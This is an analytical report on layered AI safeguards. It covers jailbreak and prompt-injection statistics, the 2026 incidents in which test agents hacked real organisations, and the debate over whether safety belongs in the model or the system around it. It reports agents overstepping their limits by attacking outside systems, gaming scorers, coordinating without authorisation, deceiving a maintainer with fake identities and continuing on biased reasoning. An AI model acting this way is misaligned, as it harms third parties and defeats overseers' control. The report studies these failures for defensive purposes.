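The guard model alone gave almost as much protection as the full stack, and the small difference could be due to chance. The other six layers together did slightly better than the best of them alone, but worse than separate tests suggested. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked those six one at a time, 47% of the requests got past every one of them, but 57% got through when the six were combined.

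Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given an even more misleading prediction of about 14%. One reason is that each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts the same refusals six times.

The guard model was also less dependable against a second kind of attack, in which another AI model rewrote the requests. This attack got past it 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

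The extra layers made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Out of 100, it refused 8 without safeguards, 26 with the guard model and 83 with all seven layers. The full stack refused 23 requests that no single layer had refused, because some layers changed the text that others then processed. A bank that added the six weaker layers to a guard model like this one would turn away most honest customers and gain little or no protection.

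Commercial systems can do much better, though they vary. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of widely known jailbreak techniques on leading models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested each product as a whole, so the results don't show how much each layer contributed. Their attacks also did not adapt to the model's answers. They advise developers to build in several failsafes, as aircraft makers do so that a plane can land after one engine fails.

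### Prompt-injection results in 2026

The late-2025 figure for prompt injection was about 50% success within ten tries. If every try were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 6.7% chance, because a 93.3% chance of failure repeated ten times leaves about a 50% chance that every try fails. The actual average for a first try was probably higher, because the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that some targets are weaker than others and attackers beat those early.

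Success rates also depend heavily on who is attacking and how. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier test, which used especially strong attacks, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times as often as in the competition.

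Anthropic publishes some results both with and without the safeguards around its models, which helps to show what those safeguards add. VentureBeat compared the figures for two models released in 2026:

| Model and task | Measure | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February), using a computer through its screen | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
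| Claude Opus 4.8 (May), using a web browser | Success per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The safeguards cut successful attacks by about 98% in the May test, but by only about a quarter in the February test. The tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from better safeguards and how much from giving attackers 200 attempts. The task alone can make a large difference. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without extra safeguards.

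Results improved again with Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

### Comparing these rates with safety targets

Some industries set a target of one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, and zero failures in 129 scenarios is far from enough to show that a system meets it. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

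Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those tested. In June 2026, Willison commented on a case in which all 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. Willison thought that the way developers train their models was making attacks much harder, but still advised against using a system where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

Safety targets usually cover a whole system in use, while a jailbreak rate often describes the failure of one barrier. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a developer could record an incident each time an attack triggers a safeguard. A fairly high incident rate might be acceptable, because several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm.

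A fair comparison also needs to include how often attacks happen and how much harm each successful one does. Suppose the bank's agent reads 1,000 letters an hour, one letter in 10,000 is malicious, and 0.5% of malicious letters succeed. That makes one successful attack every 2,000 hours, which is 500 times the rate allowed by a target of one per million hours. If each success costs the bank at most £100, it loses at most about £440 a year. The bank might well accept that, but a hospital could not accept a syringe pump that gave the wrong dose once every 2,000 hours.

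This estimate assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. A valve does not stick more often because somebody noticed it stick, but a thief who finds a letter that works can send it a thousand times or sell it to others. The bank's losses could then pass £440 within minutes, unless it also limits the agent's total daily payments.

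## Which layers failed in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

The estimates above concern attacks by people. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real organisations or people without being told to. In a fourth case, an ordinary user's personal agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, sorted what went wrong into failures of the model, of the system around it, and of both, as part of an argument for a new safety architecture.

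### The four cases

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, because it wanted to see what the models could do without them, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the agents. It intended each agent to work alone, but agents used a shared internal service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

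METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They soon learned to produce the right flags without doing the work, but believed the automated scorer would check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to get around.

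After OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar flag-finding exercises, run with an outside firm called Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

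The UK institute, AISI, had deliberately allowed internet access and, like the two companies, had turned off the classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

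The gym case happened in everyday use. According to an ABC News report that Lu and Bengio summarise, an Australian man asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on a class waiting list. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved the man to third. He had not asked for the removal and told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the person's place.

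### Sorting the failures by level

Lu and Bengio's table has ten kinds of failure. In simplified form, with the main examples of each, it looks like this:

| Level | Failure | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reaching a goal by an unintended route | Hugging Face, UK test, gym |
| Model | Deception | Hugging Face, UK test |
| Both | Unauthorised coordination between agents | Hugging Face |
| Both | Unclear limits on what the agent may do | UK test |
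| Both | Failure to stop or ask a person | Hugging Face, Claude tests, UK test |
| System | An environment that did not contain the agent | Hugging Face, Claude tests |
| System | Tools or access broader than the task needed | Hugging Face, UK test, gym |
| System | Weak checks on identity | Claude tests |
| System | Weak checks on permission | Hugging Face, gym |
| System | Inadequate monitoring | Hugging Face, Claude tests, UK test |

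Lu and Bengio say that each level marks the main location of a failure, not its only cause. Reports from the organisations involved support most of the entries, but the "system" rows combine failures for which different parties were responsible. OpenAI ran the environment that failed to contain its agents. In the Claude tests, the weak passwords belonged to the companies that the agents broke into, so Anthropic could not fix them, although it could seal its test environment. Whoever wrote the gym's booking software was responsible for the missing permission check.

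In all three groups of tests, the agent had a task that it could not complete as intended, a trigger that also has no separate row in the table. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of the three Claude incidents, the agent turned to outside targets after it had trouble reaching the fictional one. At AISI, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed.

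AISI's agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to finish properly, so broken tasks do not explain all the misbehavior. Still, checking beforehand that each task was solvable would have removed one source of pressure from all three sets of tests.

### Three models without the same barrier

The Claude tests come closest to a comparison of models, because the same barrier was missing each time. The models had internet access but thought they didn't, and no classifier monitored them, yet they behaved differently from one another.

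| Model | What it concluded about its target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest | The company was real, but must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet might be real, but was probably simulated | Published the malicious package |
| An internal research model, the newest | The target was simulated, then, late in the run, real | Stopped, after breaking into one company's application |

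With the barrier gone, only the model's own behaviour limited the damage. The newest model stopped without being told to, which is what developers hope training will achieve, but only after scanning about 9,000 targets. Anthropic said in July that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, though it warned that this was not a controlled comparison.

The warning is justified because the sample is small. In five runs, a model recognised that its target was real and then had to decide whether to continue. Four of these runs used Opus 4.7 and one used the newest model, and only the newest model's run stopped. If the choice of model made no difference and each run was equally likely to be the one that stopped, there was still a one-in-five chance that it would be the newest model's.

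The models also saw different evidence. Opus 4.7's target had the same name as the fictional company in its instructions, which gave the model some reason to think it was allowed to attack. The newest model's target had no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 also doesn't fit the trend, since it was newer than Opus 4.7 and its behaviour worried Anthropic most.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) reports later tests in which researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs. The newest model went on attacking in most of these restarts, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Lu and Bengio accurately describe an older model that continued and a newer one that stopped, but the models' usual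 behaviour differed less than those runs suggest.

Anthropic's replication is better evidence that work on the model can help. The company ran several models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, and found that more training on good behaviour reduced one of the faults involved. Even 30% is far too high for an agent with an open internet connection and no other safeguards.

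It is also uncertain whether the lower rate would hold outside a simulation. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might be more careful with real targets, or they might just as readily conclude that a real target was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in the separate inquiry into the UK test, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

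### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as people intend. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so their mistake was arguably reasonable. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. It now found that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let them continue.

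The strongest evidence concerned Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this in about 1% of its steps. When researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. It abandoned its original plan only when a message explicitly stated that the system was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

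Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found something similar for the UK institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

Between July and September, Anthropic examined the model more closely, but the facts about the missing barrier stayed the same. A company that stops investigating once it finds an open internet connection will record a system failure and may never learn that the model would have gone ahead anyway.

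### Warnings that nobody connected

A two-level scheme of model and system leaves out the people who decide whether a test should continue. OpenAI's timeline suggests their decisions mattered a great deal.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; at around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity |
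| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board; they advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests restart |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet, with a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
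| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents may be responsible |

The human response failed more than the monitoring software did, although Lu and Bengio list this under inadequate monitoring and write that the tests continued until monitoring set off a wider investigation on 19 July. Monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and staff correctly traced it to agents passing messages during a test, but they let the test continue. A week later, OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

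Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem in early July. It had repaired the flaw the agents were using, but they still had impossible tasks and the same habits, and found another route within two days.

OpenAI's remedies include new rules as well as new software. It is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Such a rule would probably have stopped the June run. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the June alert arrived much earlier than that and did not help.

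The explanation of why people missed the warnings comes from OpenAI alone, and outsiders have not checked it. METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which covered the agents' behaviour in June and July but not the company's investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

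The companies had also received a more general warning in May, when METR published a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, based on information the four companies supplied. The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from closed-off environments.

Anthropic and AISI also made organisational mistakes. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, and mostly checked only a sample of records afterwards. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

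The time it took to discover each problem varied from moments to months:

| Case | When it happened | When somebody noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fourth Claude test incident | January | August | A second search of old records |
| First three Claude test incidents | From April | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| UK test | 25–28 July | 28 July | A general security alert |
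| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | At OpenAI, a security alert on 19 July |
| Gym booking | Summer | Almost at once | The user saw the result |

The longest delay was in the fourth Claude incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic had used AI agents for its July search so it could disclose quickly, but the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

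The victims did not raise the alarm either. When Anthropic reached two of the three organisations from its first incidents in late July, neither had noticed the break-in. A delay in detection determines how long a victim goes without help, even though it isn't a failure of the model or the test environment.

### Is "which layer failed?" a sound question?

The layers often weren't separate in these incidents. OpenAI's agents seem to have learned some of their bad behaviour from faulty software. During training, agents sometimes obtained answers by exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and the training process rewarded them for it. OpenAI's later review found that this behaviour increased over one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. The model had also trained during the weeks when agents could already use the message board. By July, the model had therefore probably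 learned to behave this way from a weakness in the training system in May, and fixing the weakness no longer removed the behaviour.

Anthropic tested a version of this idea by training a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, which it had not done to that degree before the extra training. In the spring, Anthropic had found problems in over 10% of its real training environments, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. But Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so flawed environments may explain only part of what happened.

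The system around a model also changes how the model acts. In preliminary tests, OpenAI gave its agents the standing instructions and software from Codex, its coding product. Their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier rate, with no change to the weights. But instructions don't always work. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 partway through its attack which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

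It isn't quite accurate to say that a safeguard failed when somebody had turned it off. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. A newer monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's faulty reasoning misled the monitor too. Common-cause failures like this make stacked safeguards weaker than they look.

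Even when the layers are separate, the blame can't be divided between them by percentage. Suppose that 100 test runs have an open internet connection by mistake, and that the model does serious harm in 80% of them, as Mythos 5 did in the replication, for a total of 80 harmful runs. A model with a 30% rate would reduce the total to 30. Checks that closed 90% of the open connections would reduce it to 8, and both improvements together would reduce it to 3. Completely fixing either fault would have prevented all 80, so there is no basis for attributing 50 to the model and 30 to the connection. Dividing the blame is even harder in the Hugging Face case, because the agents made the opening themselves.

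It is more useful to ask which changes would have prevented or limited the harm, and who could have made them. The answers below follow from the reports, except the policy for the gym, which is inferred from what went wrong.

| Case | Safety research | Deployment control | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Train agents to report that a task is impossible | Close every route from the test environment to the internet | Pause a test when staff can't rule out a serious alert |
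| Claude tests | Train models to stop when a target may be real | Verify before each run that the environment is sealed | Agree with the outside firm on who checks the connection |
| UK test | Train models not to deceive outsiders to finish a task | Limit the sites that an agent can reach, and watch it live | Justify internet access afresh for more capable models |
| Gym | Train agents to ask before affecting somebody else | Check who owns a booking before cancelling it | Decide who may cancel, and test that the software enforces it |

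The evidence is strongest for the control column. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, and AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Laboratories can follow that advice because they own their test environments. In the gym booking case, however, the man on the waiting list did not own the booking software, and the person who lost a place had no say in which agent he used, what its developer had trained it to do, or whether anyone had checked the gym's permissions.

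## Is safety a property of the model or of the system around it?

The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking had enough information to determine that it should ask first. Models often have much less. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* that this lack of information limits how much safety anyone can build into a model. The essay appeared in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

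### The argument from missing context

Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether a model's answer does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model can't see that, and a person with bad intentions can leave it out of the request.
3. A model that has to judge without those facts will make mistakes in both directions, helping some attackers and refusing some honest users.
4. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its answers.

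Their main example is phishing. Suppose a thief who wants the passwords of the bank's employees asks a model for a polite email telling an employee that a project is due today and that the details are behind a link. A real manager might send the same email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To guarantee that it never writes a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, including the bank's own marketing. Software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious addresses protects the bank better, and it works no matter who or what wrote the email.

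Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but the thief in this example has not used one, so there is no broken safeguard to fix. They made a similar point about disinformation, noting that a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

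The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They left out cases where people rely on a model's wrong legal or medical advice, and agreed that studying the model makes sense there. They also allowed exceptions within misuse for copyrighted text that a model has memorised and for sexual images of children. A model should refuse to make such images because they are harmful whatever anybody does with them.

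They originally listed a third exception, sexual images of adults who have not consented, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone consented. They still thought developers should find it worthwhile to block all nude images, because that sacrifices far less than blocking all emails. This correction weakens the claim in the essay's title more than the exceptions do, because it means that a model can be a good place for a safeguard even when it lacks the context, as long as refusing everything similar means giving up little compared with the harm.

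The information available to a safeguard matters more than whether it is inside or outside the model, and moving it outside doesn't necessarily provide more context. Fable 5's classifiers are outside the model but, like the model, have access only to the conversation. Anthropic vets organisations for Mythos 5, so it also knows who is asking.

### Where each safeguard works best

The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). He wrote that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that aligning models is not useless, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about how often safety measures belong in the model.

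Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish two aims that developers usually pursue in the same round of training. Alignment is meant to make a model follow people's intentions and values, which depend heavily on context. Capability control is meant to set limits that hold in every context, even against someone trying hard to get round them. They give the example of blocking detailed practical guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

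The argument from missing context does not apply to requests that no purpose would justify answering, because the model can refuse them whatever the purpose. A fixed limit on these requests also defeats the common trick of presenting a harmful request as a question for a class, since the claimed context does not affect the answer.

Somebody still has to decide where to set the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that a would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping one. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that they have not solved this problem. They want limits in the training data, the weights and the surrounding software, because none of the three is enough alone.

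They also suspect that most of the usefulness a model loses in safety training comes from capability control rather than alignment, and cite needless refusals as a sign of this. This is a conjecture, because developers mix the two kinds of training and nobody can easily separate their effects. If it is right, drawing the limits more narrowly would recover much of that usefulness.

Applied to four kinds of request, these arguments lead to roughly the following answers:

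| Request | Could facts the model can't see make it acceptable? | What would refusing everything similar cost? | Most useful safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | No | Almost nothing | The model's training and the developer's filters |
| Ways to make a pathogen deadlier | Hardly ever | Some medical research | Training and filters, with vetted access for neighbouring research |
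| Code that exploits a software flaw | Yes, if the software's owner has agreed | A lot of defensive security work | Vetted access, monitoring and fast repairs |
| A persuasive email | Yes, if the link is honest | Most business writing | Mail scanners and blocked addresses |

### Robots that can see the danger

A robot's model may have more context than the safeguards around it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the arguments for putting safety inside and outside the large general-purpose models that now help robots see, plan and move.

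The argument for building safety into the model is that training can improve a robot's behaviour in situations that nobody listed in advance. A robot needs some general understanding of the world to recognise that a soft toy does not belong on a hot stove. A conventional safety filter can prevent collisions and limit the arm's force, but it can't detect that danger, because placing a toy on a stove is an ordinary movement. It also can't determine when handing somebody a knife is dangerous.

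The argument against relying on the model itself for safety is that nothing stops the robot's arm when the model is wrong. Serious accidents are rare in robot training data, so the model has the fewest examples of the failures that matter most. A separate AI judge could review the robot's plans, but it can also hallucinate or be manipulated by an attack, and the robot may still move unsafely while carrying out a sensible plan.

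Kim and colleagues propose two gates. The first reviews each plan and sends unsuitable ones back. The second checks each movement against physical limits just before the robot makes it. In the care home described earlier, the first gate might reject a plan to carry hot soup over a sleeping resident, and the second would limit the force if the robot bumped into someone anyway.

They call this kind of design necessary and make a good case that the second gate is. The first gate is less certain to help because it has to judge what a plan means, so it would probably be another AI model, with the weaknesses they describe in AI judges.

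### Who knows the context now?

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay in 2024, most people used language models to produce text. Agents now read files, visit websites and receive the results of their actions, so they often have much more information about their situation than chatbots did then.

The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that knowing the context is not enough. Mythos 5 had good evidence that its targets were real but reasoned badly about it. More context would not have fixed that, though better training might have. The essay's argument was always weaker for accidents than for misuse, and accidents of this kind are a larger part of the problem now that models can act.

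For misuse, the argument has held up well, because attackers can hide their purpose from an agent too. Anthropic has described a spying operation in which people chose companies and government agencies as targets and built attack software around its coding agent, Claude Code. They divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, which Claude carried out without the context that would have revealed their purpose.

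The developer can do better than the model in such a case because it can look at all the tasks from one account. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that reviewing an account afterwards is far easier than judging a single request, since the reviewer may have hundreds of requests to examine and sometimes the resulting attack as well.

The bank has a different advantage because it knows which accounts a customer holds, what it owes that customer and which of its employees test its security. But it can't see whether the same customer is trying the same trick on other banks.

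| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The conversation, the files it opens and the results of its actions | Whether the user is honest, and what happens to its answers |
| Developer | Patterns across many requests and customers | The deployer's private records |
| Deployer | Its own customers, permissions and records | Attacks on other organisations |
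| Owner of the target, such as the gym | Who may do what on its own systems | Which model an attacker uses, and for what |

Whether the model or the deployer is better placed to prevent harm depends on the case. A bank that deploys a model is usually best placed to protect its own money, because it has the records and wants to prevent the loss. But in deliberate misuse the deployer may be the attacker, as with the spies who built software around Claude Code. Anthropic could at least watch what they did, which would have been impossible if they had been running the model on their own computers.

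### Open-weight models

Anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter that comes with the model and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can't see their requests, suspend their accounts or recall the copies.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside tests found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading more than three million times a month. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

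Open weights have benefits too. They let outside researchers study models close to the most capable ones, spread control over the technology more widely, and help defenders who can't get access to a restricted model such as Mythos. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen.

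Open models are now only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models as of 3 December 2026 and looked up when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI, using tests of cybersecurity skill.

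| Comparison | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days |
| General ability, best from the US | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, from China | 6–7 months |

Companies may have had equally good private models earlier, so the gap to the best models in existence is probably larger. However, the cybersecurity figure predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and that gap may have shrunk since. If these figures are a guide, a developer that withholds a dangerous ability from the public gains about three to seven months before someone else makes it freely available.

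### What happened to GLM-5.3's safeguards

Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 could be dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai therefore held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the safeguards and gave access only to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen list three layers of protection: software that screened risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

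*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute the model freely. The first two layers were software around the model, so anyone who runs the weights can leave those layers out.

The only remaining protection was the model's training, which was weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in the result. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had been less severe about the previous version, calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed" in its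 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

Irregular, the firm that had run the flag-finding exercises for Anthropic, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed 3 of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better.

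### Which safeguards survive retraining?

No safeguard survives unlimited retraining. Casper and colleagues say that developers can only hope to make harmful changes to a model expensive enough to put people off. Their review, together with the tests of unlearning described earlier, suggests this order:

| Safeguard | How a user with the weights can remove it | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | Leave out the software | Not at all |
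| Trained refusals | Fine-tune the model | Poorly |
| Unlearning | Fine-tune for longer | Up to several hundred steps of training in outside tests |
| Removing a whole scientific field from the training data | Teach the model the field again | Best so far, with mixed results |

The effects of filtering training data seem to last longer when the filter targets a whole technical field rather than a narrow scientific topic. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. One attempt had little effect on gpt-oss. Another greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological hazards and used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

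Filtering is poorly suited to hacking because much of the knowledge is dual use. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can remove a model's ability to attack while leaving its ability to defend. Filtering, the most durable safeguard, is therefore more promising for biology than for cybersecurity, where a capable open-weight model is already in circulation.

This supports each side of the 2024 debate in a different field. For biology, O'Keefe's point becomes more important, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can build a lasting safeguard only into the weights themselves. For cybersecurity, no known change to the weights would last and still leave the model useful to defenders, so the main protection has to come from outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor said.

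Part of their case on biology is now dated, though. In 2024 they wrote that the information was already on the internet and that the practical work, such as obtaining materials and keeping cell cultures alive, was the hard part. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating its newest model as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. This was a developer's cautious judgement and does not prove that a beginner could finish the laboratory work. But it would be risky to assume that models still add little to what a search engine provides.

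### Defences outside any AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted people to judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. In 2024 they rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. An experiment at Epoch AI shows how much has changed since then.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build a web page that could read files on the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026.

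Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the team had spent over $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests. They spent a similar amount trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release.

Neither Z.ai nor any other company that hosted the model blocked the work. The team had truthfully described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could have made the same claim. The phishing argument therefore also applies to a much more serious attack. A model that refused such requests would have stopped a criminal, but also the researchers who got the flaw fixed.

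The remedies that Ament and colleagues recommend apply to how software makers release fixes, not to AI models. Software makers can keep fixes private until they are ready to distribute them, deliver them sooner, and avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that attackers could combine. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a fix is public for a full week before users receive it, an attacker who needs two days to write an exploit has five days left to use it.

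Restrictions on closed models can give defenders time to make such repairs. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and organisations in Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months later. Any flaw found but not yet repaired by then was still open to attackers with a similar tool.

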